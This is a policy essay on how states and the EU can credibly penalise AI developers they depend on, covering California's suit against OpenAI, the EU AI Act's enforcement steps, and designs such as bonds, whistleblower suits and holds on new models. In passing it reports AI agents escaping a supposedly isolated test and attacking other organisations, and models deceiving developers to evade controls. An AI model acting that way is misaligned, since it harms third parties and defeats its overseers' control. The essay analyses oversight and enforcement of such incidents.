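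That is 400 times the $2,500 penalty in Bonta's suit, yet he did not bring either of his claims directly under the newer law. This may be because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. As enacted, it treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face attack. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own plan, so Bonta might still use it to support his argument that OpenAI acted unlawfully.

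New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law puts a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. The department could threaten to revoke Standard Chartered's licence, but AI developers hold no such licence. For companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, these penalties are credible but small, and they probably serve mainly to support the reporting duties.

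### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws, and AI companies have reason to want it to. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to put an override into the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Bonta joined a coalition of 36 attorneys general from both parties in opposing the override, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. Congress left it out of the bill.

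In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept burdensome ones. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so the department has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. One likely argument is that a state may not burden commerce in the rest of the country. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in 2023, when it upheld a California rule on how farmers in other states must keep pigs to sell pork in California.

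There is a reasonable case for a single national law. Developers sell the same models in every state, and 50 sets of rules could be costly without making anyone safer. A state with no AI industry might also impose rules whose costs fall almost entirely on Californians, as American penalties on Volkswagen fell partly on German workers. The case is weaker while Congress has no safety law to replace the states' laws. Legislators are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, and they could combine that requirement with an override of state laws.

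A federal override of state AI laws would threaten the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois more than Bonta's suit. The ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, and a law against deceiving consumers is one of these. Under a similar override, Bonta could probably still seek penalties for misleading statements. The orders he wants would be more vulnerable, because OpenAI could argue that a judge who tells it how to test its models is in effect regulating AI.

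## The European Union and the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to investigate developers of general-purpose AI models, fine them and take their models off the European market. The United States could punish Volkswagen severely because Americans had plenty of other cars to buy, but if Europeans lost an American model, most of the alternatives would also be American.

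### Buying American models and building European ones

Europe gets much less tax and employment from the leading developers than California does, and depends on them mainly as a customer. América TeVé's *UE actuará contra deepfakes generados con IA, imágenes ilícitas y hackeos*, an Associated Press story in Spanish, describes the EU as a distant third in AI behind the United States and China, and reports that the EU now considers its deep reliance on American software companies a systemic vulnerability.

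The American government can also cut off Europe's access to American AI models. According to La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose release abroad Washington had tightly restricted. A European official expected this to happen again.

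The EU is trying to build its own AI industry. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion of public and private investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Strong European developers would eventually make it easier for the Commission to punish an American one, but it has to enforce the Act before they exist.

### From a request to a fine

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can start with informal talks, which the Act calls a structured dialogue, and then take formal steps.

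| Step | What the Commission can do | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Insist on a stated legal basis and purpose, and ask for more time |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself or appoint experts | Challenge an expert's independence |
| Corrective measures | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Comment first, except in urgent cases, and offer commitments |
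| Preliminary findings | Set out the suspected breach | See the evidence and reply within a period of at least 21 days |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must also warn the firm that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The firm can also be fined for refusing to answer or to give access to a model. If a developer offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a serious risk, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission make the offer binding and close the matter. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that a general EU law on product safety checks also applies to AI developers. That law gives them the right to comment before a corrective measure is taken.

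The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to ask for the same access as the developer's employees, including to the model's weights and source code. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record the Commission's tests. The British and American testing bodies have no such powers.

The Commission can ask questions, test a model or request corrective measures without opening formal proceedings. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can order interim measures, which may include keeping the model off the market. A developer cannot easily escape a fine by dragging out an investigation. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years.

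The firm's reply to the preliminary findings can run to 50 pages, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the Commission's documents unredacted. These rights slow enforcement, but they also reduce r, the chance that a firm is punished even though it obeyed the rules. A developer facing an American export-control order has much less opportunity to challenge the evidence.

### The maximum fine and the cost of a ban

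The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a developer's turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion,

or about 11 days' sales. The Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, which helps companies that are growing quickly. If this developer's turnover had doubled from €20 billion in a year, the maximum would be only €600 million.

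Withdrawing the model would also harm its users. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten million Europeans use it at work, it saves each of them an hour a week worth €35, and their employers pay €5 a week per person for it. Losing it would then cost Europe a net €300 million a week if users had no substitute. Suppose also that the developer makes a fifth of its sales in Europe.

| | No substitute | Rival models replace nine-tenths of the benefit |
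|---|---|---|
| Users' loss per week | €300 million | €30 million |
| Developer's lost sales per week | €154 million | €154 million |
| Time until users' loss equals the maximum fine | 4 weeks | 40 weeks |

If European users have no substitute for a banned model, they lose almost twice as much as the developer loses in sales, and the developer can expect the Commission to give way quickly. If there are good substitutes, the developer loses about five times as much in sales as users lose. The second case is probably closer to the truth because several companies now sell comparable models, although businesses that have built a model into their own software would need time to switch. But a ban on one developer is less useful if its rivals have committed the same breach. For example, banning both OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' attacks on other organisations would remove many of the substitutes.

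A fine does not have this problem, but it may not deter a developer that could gain more than €1.2 billion by releasing a model early or spending less on safety.

### What the Commission has done since August

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' attacks before the public learned of them, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. The Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, although those rules had applied for almost a year.

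The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how they monitored models already on sale. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies by 1 September.

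Ten days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for developers "to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall their models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office reportedly judged insufficient. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) repeated Euronews' account but noted that The Next Web had not verified it.

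On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the earlier requests and did report incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer, but the threat of a fine does little to help it discover incidents the developer has missed.

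As of 9 November 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine or any restriction on a model under these powers. Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possibility.

### Whether the Act covers a failed test

The Commission may lack the legal power to punish the summer's attacks. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption covers the tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main authors, agree that there is a gap and want legislators to close it, La Gazette France reports.

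Regnier replied that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the European market, for example through a cyberattack. This would explain why the Commission asked which incidents had happened in Europe. His reading fits the Act's purpose, since a cyberattack does the same harm whether or not the model behind it was still being tested. But the exemption depends on what the developer was doing, and a court might not accept that damage in Europe removes it. The Commission would have a safer case if it found that a developer had given a misleading answer to a request, or had failed to monitor a model already on sale.

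### Threats from Washington

In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December, after the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States.

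Another government would deliberately cause the collateral harm, as in Saudi Arabia's dispute with Britain over BAE. The threats are also well suited to undermining Europe's attempt to become less dependent, because its new computing centres need American chips and Mistral is its best-known developer.

Trade pressure appears to have delayed one fine on Google, but it has not stopped the Commission from fining American companies. In September 2025 the Commission postponed the fine for several days, reportedly because its trade commissioner feared for a tariff agreement with Washington, and then fined the company €2.95 billion. In July 2026, after the December threats, it fined Google a further €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. Google changed its search results in September so that they no longer favoured its own services, according to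 etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

But they may have made the fines smaller. The €890 million was roughly 0.25% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, while the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10%. At the same fraction of the maximum, the AI developer with €40 billion in turnover would pay about €30 million. Fines are also commonly well below the maximum for other reasons, including the seriousness and duration of the breach. The Google case was also slow. The Commission had opened proceedings over the company's search results in March 2024, so a lack of AI fines after three months proves little.

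### European firms and the AI Office

European companies have also pressed for leniency. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028.

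The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay suggests that the EU will soften AI rules that its own industry finds costly, as it did with carmakers' carbon dioxide targets. It is weaker evidence of how the EU will treat frontier developers, because the timetable for enforcing their duties did not change.

The Commission created the AI Office in 2024, inside the department that runs its digital policy, both to help Europeans develop and use AI and to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Unlike the Minerals Management Service, the Office deals with different companies in its two roles. It mostly promotes European ones, while the most likely targets of its enforcement are American. This could make it harsher towards foreign developers and gentler with Mistral. But it also has a reason to spare American firms, because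 its job includes spreading the use of AI and many European businesses build their products on American models.

Its lack of independence probably matters more. Japan's nuclear regulator can keep a reactor closed without asking the industry minister. In the EU, the members of the Commission decide collectively whether to fine an AI developer, so those responsible for trade and industry have a say.

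The AI Office is also small for its task. América TeVé reported that the office was adding 38 people to supervise companies from start-ups to OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Benifei doubted whether the office had enough political support, autonomy and technical staff to act quickly.

### The argument for cooperating first

The Commission maintains that the Act is working as intended and says several companies have already complied with its requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said that some developers received no request in August because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. She told journalists in November that enforcement always begins with requests for information.

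This is a reasonable defence. Ayres and Braithwaite also recommended starting with persuasion, and a new regulator needs to learn how the developers work before it can judge what they should have done. A hasty fine that a court later cancelled would damage the Commission's credibility more than a few months of questions would. Binding commitments could achieve more than a fine if they required a developer to secure its tests and let outsiders check them.

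If the AI Office did find the developers' voluntary documents insufficient, its formal requests were a small step up Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but Benifei wants it to go further. He argued in Key4biz's *AI Act e obblighi di trasparenza* that voluntary transparency was not enough and that the Office should use its powers to access models, evaluate them independently and impose corrective measures where necessary.

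The Commission would find it easier to insist on evaluating a model than to ban it, because Europeans could keep using the model during the evaluation. It is building secure environments for these evaluations, according to etailment. It can also hire outside experts, but it must consider whether they have worked for any developer in the previous year. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for a developer in that period, because developers are the main customers for such testing.

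## Which enforcement designs survive dependence

A government that depends on a firm can still threaten it credibly if the penalty is well designed. The table shows what enforcers in the main cases threatened and what they did. Several firms had more than one reason to reform, so the last column records what followed a sanction without assuming that the sanction caused it.

| Case | What the state needed | Sanction threatened | Sanction carried out | Observed result |
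|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP, United States | Military fuel, Gulf oil | Exclusion from new contracts and leases | Suspension for 15 months, with waivers | Five years of outside audits |
| Tepco, Japan | Electricity, money for Fukushima | No restart of its idle reactors | Ban on moving fuel for 32 months | Security good enough for the regulator |
| Boeing, prosecutors | Airliners, military aircraft, jobs | Conviction and a monitor | Fines, charge dropped | Consultant whom Boeing chose |
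| Boeing, FAA | The same | Limit on 737 MAX output | Limit since January 2024, raised twice | Less rework, by Boeing's own figures |
| HSBC, United States | Financial stability | Conviction, perhaps loss of its charter | Payments of $1.92 billion, suspended charge | New managers, secret monitoring reports |
| Wells Fargo, United States | Bank lending | No growth until it reformed | Cap for over seven years | Reforms that satisfied the Fed |
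| BAE, Britain | Saudi security help, a fighter contract | Prosecution for bribery | Saudi inquiry stopped, small settlement in another case | Reforms, mostly before the settlement |
| Volkswagen, Germany | Jobs, tax revenue | Fine and recall | €1 billion fine, compulsory repairs | Some repairs later found unlawful |
| Volkswagen, United States | Little | Criminal charges, no approval for new diesels | $4.3 billion in penalties, up to $14.7 billion for cars and owners | Admission of the fraud |
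| Anthropic, Pentagon | AI for classified work | Exclusion from military supply | Exclusion, partly struck down in court | Anthropic kept its two limits |
| OpenAI, California | Tax revenue | Penalties and court-ordered safeguards | None yet | Lawsuit pending |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, EU | AI models | Fines, withdrawal of models | None yet | Partial answers to questions |

Let V be the value of the future compliance that a penalty protects, and K its collateral cost. Backing down may also cost the enforcer something, such as having to admit publicly that it is ignoring its own rule. If that cost is B, the enforcer carries out the penalty when

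V + B > K.

A good design can lower K, raise B, or give the decision to somebody who bears less of K, such as a separate nuclear regulator or a foreign prosecutor. Wells Fargo's growth cap and Boeing's production limit lowered K by letting customers keep what they already had.

### Penalties triggered by stated facts

A legislature can raise B by fixing a penalty in advance and specifying the facts that trigger it. An official who wants to spare the firm must then break the law or find an exception, instead of quietly doing nothing.

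American banking law has worked this way since 1991. The system, called prompt corrective action, is based on a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank whose capital falls below a set level must produce a plan to restore it and faces limits on growth in the meantime. If capital falls to 2% of the bank's assets, regulators normally have 90 days to take control.

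The triggers did not work well in the financial crisis. More than 300 insured banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the deposit insurance fund, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors. The auditors found that the system had not prevented losses to the fund, according to American Banker's *GAO*. One reason is that a bank's capital falls only after its loans have gone bad. The auditors considered adding an earlier trigger, such as the quality of a bank's loans or their concentration in one market, but warned that it might be difficult to implement.

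Firms can also look healthy by the chosen measure when they are not. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until just before it failed in March 2023, because its reported capital left out losses on bonds it had not yet sold. Officials then protected all its depositors under an exception that Congress wrote into the 1991 law for failures that threaten the financial system. So even an automatic rule may leave officials some discretion over the largest firms, where dependence is greatest.

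*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes adapting banking's method to AI models that developers use internally. One proposed measure multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. Another counts hours of safety testing and gives more credit to testers with better access. For example, 1,000 hours by independent testers who can only send the model questions would count as 200, but the same hours with full access to the model's weights would count in full. Mehta describes these ratios as placeholders. A model that scored badly would automatically face controls such as stricter network isolation, more audits or slower deployment.

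Under such a scoring scheme, the agents in the Hugging Face attack might have scored close to zero for reach just before they escaped, because they were in a supposedly isolated test. Mehta partly addresses this problem by setting a minimum reach for any highly capable model. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot because the American agencies Mehta suggests for it have no power to enforce it.

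### Suits that the government does not have to start

The False Claims Act lets a private person, often an employee, sue a firm for cheating the federal government and keep part of the money recovered, so a case can start without the government deciding to bring it. The firm can owe three times what it took. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25% of the recovery if the government joins the case and 25 to 30% if it does not.

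A whistleblower's lawyer can work out whether a suit is worth bringing without considering whether the Pentagon needs the defendant's products. Suppose the lawyer sees a 30% chance of recovering $50 million, of which the whistleblower would keep 20%. The expected reward is $3 million, so the suit is worth bringing if it would cost less than that.

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) examines four groups of whistleblower suits over fraud against Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. It compares spending on the treatments named in the suits with spending on similar, unaffected treatments. The firms paid $1.9 billion in settlements, but the fall in billing for the disputed treatments saved Medicare an estimated $18.9 billion over five years. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblower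 cases of all kinds in 2018. Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful cases, so an ordinary suit probably deters much less.

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. These and earlier whistleblower suits accounted for $5.3 billion of that year's settlements and judgments. TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that the government has not yet collected some of the money, including a $1.6 billion judgment under appeal. About $5.7 billion of the total came from health care, where the government can usually find another provider, so these figures are weak evidence about firms it cannot replace.

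The government can still protect such a firm. It can take over a whistleblower's suit and then dismiss it, as National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025) explains. But it must do this in court, which is more embarrassing than never opening a case. Judges might also abolish the suits. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court rejected one constitutional challenge in September 2026 but left two others undecided, and that at least three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts. David Ogden, a lawyer who defends companies, argued in PBS's *Whistleblowers win with False Claims Act, but does it actually deter fraud?* that most cases are dismissed or abandoned because so many have no merit. If he is right, honest firms bear some of the cost of defending against them.

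The act would cover an AI developer that lied about its testing to win a federal contract, but not one that tested carelessly. Legislators could extend whistleblower rewards to safety rules, but the rewards would have to be larger than present penalties allow. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a reward of 15 to 30% would be $150,000 to $300,000. An engineer at a frontier developer may have far more at stake in salary and shares.

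### Penalties for named executives

Punishing an individual usually does little collateral harm, but the enforcer has to show who was responsible. Since 2016 Britain has required banks to tell regulators in advance which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined a former technology chief at TSB, a smaller bank, £81,620 for his part in a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. Neither penalty endangered a bank, but such cases are rare, and fines of this size matter less to highly paid executives than the damage to their careers.

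A company may also blame a junior employee, as Boeing's chief technical pilot claimed it had done to him. Some executives are also hard to replace. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A regulator that tried to ban him might face the same threat. Penalising the managers responsible for testing and security would be easier, provided they had the authority to stop a test.

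### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A firm that posts a bond sets money aside before it starts work and loses it if it breaks its obligations. The state doesn't have to collect money from a firm in trouble, and it can take the bond without stopping the firm from operating. After Texas extended bonding to all oil and gas producers in the early 2000s, small producers left fewer wells abandoned, according to research by the economist Judson Boomhower. Some also left the business, which would be a drawback for a government that depends on those firms.

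Compulsory insurance gives the insurer a reason to inspect the firm, because the insurer loses money if the firm causes harm. But insurers avoid very large or unfamiliar risks. Japanese law required ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The private policy excluded tsunamis, so the government had to cover that risk. Compensation has since exceeded ¥10 trillion.

The state may also provide cover that insurers refuse. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers sharply reduced airlines' cover for war and terrorism, and American and European governments supplied the missing cover to keep aircraft flying. If insurers refused to cover an important AI developer, its government might step in as well. A bond avoids this problem because the state already holds the money, but a bond large enough to cover a catastrophe could exclude all but the richest developers.

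### Thames Water and the public administrator

A government can try to separate a service from the company that provides it. British law allows a court to appoint a special administrator to keep an essential service running while looking for a new owner. Ministers used a version of this for Bulb, an energy retailer, when it failed in 2021. Its customers kept their supply, and the firm that bought the business later repaid almost £3 billion of public support.

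Thames Water has been a harder test. It serves 16 million people, has about £20 billion of debt, and has discharged sewage into rivers for years. In August 2025, the government lined up insolvency specialists to run it if it collapsed, according to The Independent's *Government lines up insolvency firm in case of Thames Water collapse*. By April 2026, the board of Ofwat, the water regulator, was reportedly divided over a rescue by the company's creditors (Reuters' *UK's Ofwat board split over approval for Thames Water rescue deal* (2026)).

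In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said nationalisation was the best solution for Thames Water. Its creditors offered the government a special share with veto powers, but a source close to them said they might sue if the state took control, according to Reuters' *Thames Water creditors propose 'golden share' to avoid nationalization* (2026). Within weeks, Eastern Eye's *Andy Burnham wanted to seize Thames Water* reported that he had shelved special administration for now. Officials feared a bill of up to £2 billion and defeat in court, since the law requires either insolvency or a very serious breach. No British government has yet used special administration on a water company.

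The administrator would have kept supplying water, so the design removed the worst part of K. The remaining cost still made ministers hesitate, although they might have recovered some of it by selling the company. A company weak enough to need rescuing can also bargain for immunity from ordinary penalties. The creditors' rescue plan depended on Ofwat exempting Thames from pollution fines for several years, according to UA.News' *Thames Water asks creditors for another £2.4bn*.

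An administrator for an AI developer would also risk losing its engineers to a rival within days, a risk that doesn't arise with a water company's pipes. The administrator could probably keep existing models running for a while without them, but might struggle to fix whatever had gone wrong.

### A second supplier

The most direct way to lower K is to have another supplier ready. In the early 1980s the US Air Force was unhappy with how Pratt & Whitney handled faults in the engine for its main fighters. It paid General Electric to develop an alternative, and from 1984 it split each year's orders between the two firms. Pratt & Whitney offered better warranties and improved its engine. The Air Force could order fewer engines from Pratt & Whitney, so it never had to ban the company.

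Suppose that excluding an AI developer from public contracts would cost the state $3 billion if no other company could do the work, because agencies would lose services and have to rebuild their software. With a second supplier ready, it would cost only $400 million. The exclusion would protect future compliance worth $1 billion, and backing down would cost nothing.

| | No substitute | Second supplier ready |
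|---|---|---|
| Value of compliance protected (V) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Collateral cost (K) | $3 billion | $400 million |
| Net result of carrying out the threat | Loss of $2 billion | Gain of $600 million |
| Is the threat believable? | No | Yes |

A second supplier that can do only part of the work may not be enough. If the cost K falls in proportion to the share s of the work that the second supplier can take over, K is 3 − 2.6s billion dollars, which is below $1 billion only when s exceeds about 77%. For classified work, the second supplier would also need to have passed the same lengthy security vetting as Anthropic.

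Governments tend to resent paying for a supplier they may never need. The Pentagon funded a second engine for the F-35 fighter but cancelled it in 2011, after spending about $3 billion. Even if the government keeps paying, the second supplier may fail. NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts, but Boeing's capsule malfunctioned on its first crewed flight in 2024, so NASA relied on SpaceX. When President Trump threatened SpaceX's contracts in June 2025 during a quarrel with Elon Musk, officials reportedly reviewed them and found most too important to cancel.

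### Holding back the next model

Because replacing a developer's existing services is costly, a regulator could leave them alone and instead forbid the developer to release a new model, or to begin a large training run, until it had fixed a stated fault. Customers would keep the models they already used, while the delay would help the developer's competitors. If such a hold cost the state $200 million in the invented example, the threat would be believable even without a second supplier.

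There is also a safety reason to restrict the next model. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI research that found AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. But a hold on releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. A hold on training or risky tests would be more likely to prevent such an attack, though inspectors would need to know what was happening inside the company's data centres.

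Regulators would also need a definition of a training run that the developer could not easily evade. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows how hard this is. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, almost certainly used fewer, yet it was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models. Developers can also improve results by using more computing power when a model answers a question. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data.

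Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. Its duties would begin when, for instance, its annual spending on AI research passed a set amount, and would cover matters such as insider sabotage as well as the properties of its models. Their approach suggests a workable hold, though they do not propose one. A regulator could freeze the total computing power a company uses for research, whatever it is training, without limiting the computing that serves customers. This would resemble the cap on Wells Fargo's total assets. The company might try to disguise research as work for customers, so the regulator would have to audit its records. A spending threshold could also miss a small company that had found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

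### Registration and private regulators

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models before deploying them. They would tell the government confidentially how they had trained and tested each model and what risks they knew of, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered or face penalties themselves. The government could then stop a model's deployment by suspending its registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch".

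Registration would improve detection, because the government would know which models existed and could penalise incomplete disclosure. Customers' duty to check registration would also reach foreign developers with no local office. But suspending registration has the same weakness as revoking a bank's licence. If software checked a model's registration every time it used the model, as Hadfield suggests it might, a suspension could stop thousands of businesses at once. The threat of suspension would be most credible soon after a model's release, before many customers depended on it. For an established model, the government could suspend registration for new customers only, which would limit growth without interrupting existing customers' work.

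In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose handing daily supervision to private companies. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license and audit the private regulators. Every AI company would have to hire one, whereas Ball's private bodies would be optional for developers. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better technical methods of supervision than governments could develop. Clark works for Anthropic, which such regulators would supervise.

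A private regulator depends on the developer's fees, though not on its models for national defence. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so losing one client could ruin a specialised regulator. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, which gave it a clear reason not to upset the company. The government could protect private regulators by assigning them to developers for fixed terms, though this would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. The government would also have to be willing to revoke a bad regulator's licence, which would be difficult if only two or three regulators existed.

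### Shared faults, foreign rivals and misused powers

A second supplier is of little use if it has the same fault as the first, which may be the case with OpenAI and Anthropic. Mehta points out that a technique for defeating one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere. In the invented example, excluding both suppliers would raise the cost back to at least $3 billion. A regulator could instead block each developer's next model until that developer fixed the fault, because existing services would continue in the meantime. This would not help if the fault were already dangerous in models on sale.

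A hold on every American developer might benefit Chinese ones. A two-month hold would let foreign rivals gain at most about two months, which a government might accept after a serious incident. But the restrictions on Tepco and Wells Fargo lasted for years, and a hold of that length could change which country leads. To keep holds short, an AI regulator would need clear tests for lifting them and enough staff to apply those tests quickly. Registration would put foreign developers under the same rules when they sold in the country, but not when they competed with its companies elsewhere.

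Penalties based on a company's own reports may also discourage it from reporting. Suppose a developer believes that if it conceals an incident, it has a 30% chance of being caught and fined $100 million. It will report the incident voluntarily only if the penalty for a reported one is below $30 million. The Justice Department already reduces some False Claims Act penalties for firms that come forward. Legislators could do the same for AI incidents and reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI withheld details of dozens of incidents. If a court accepts that claim, it could treat the concealment more seriously than the incidents. Rewards for whistleblowers would also help by raising the chance of discovery.

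Power to hold back a model or suspend its registration could easily be misused. An administration that excluded Anthropic over a contract clause might use this power for similar purposes, and developers would then have less reason to obey the safety rules. Carrigan and Harrington observe that an agency with discretion over which firms to target is also more exposed to pressure from interest groups. Automatic triggers limit such abuse, but officials cannot list every dangerous fact in advance. As a compromise, Mehta proposes publishing an index of how fast AI capabilities are rising. Officials would have to address the index publicly but could depart from it. For a hold on a single company, courts could require the regulator to produce its evidence promptly. The hold could stay in force during the review, so that a developer could not escape it by suing.
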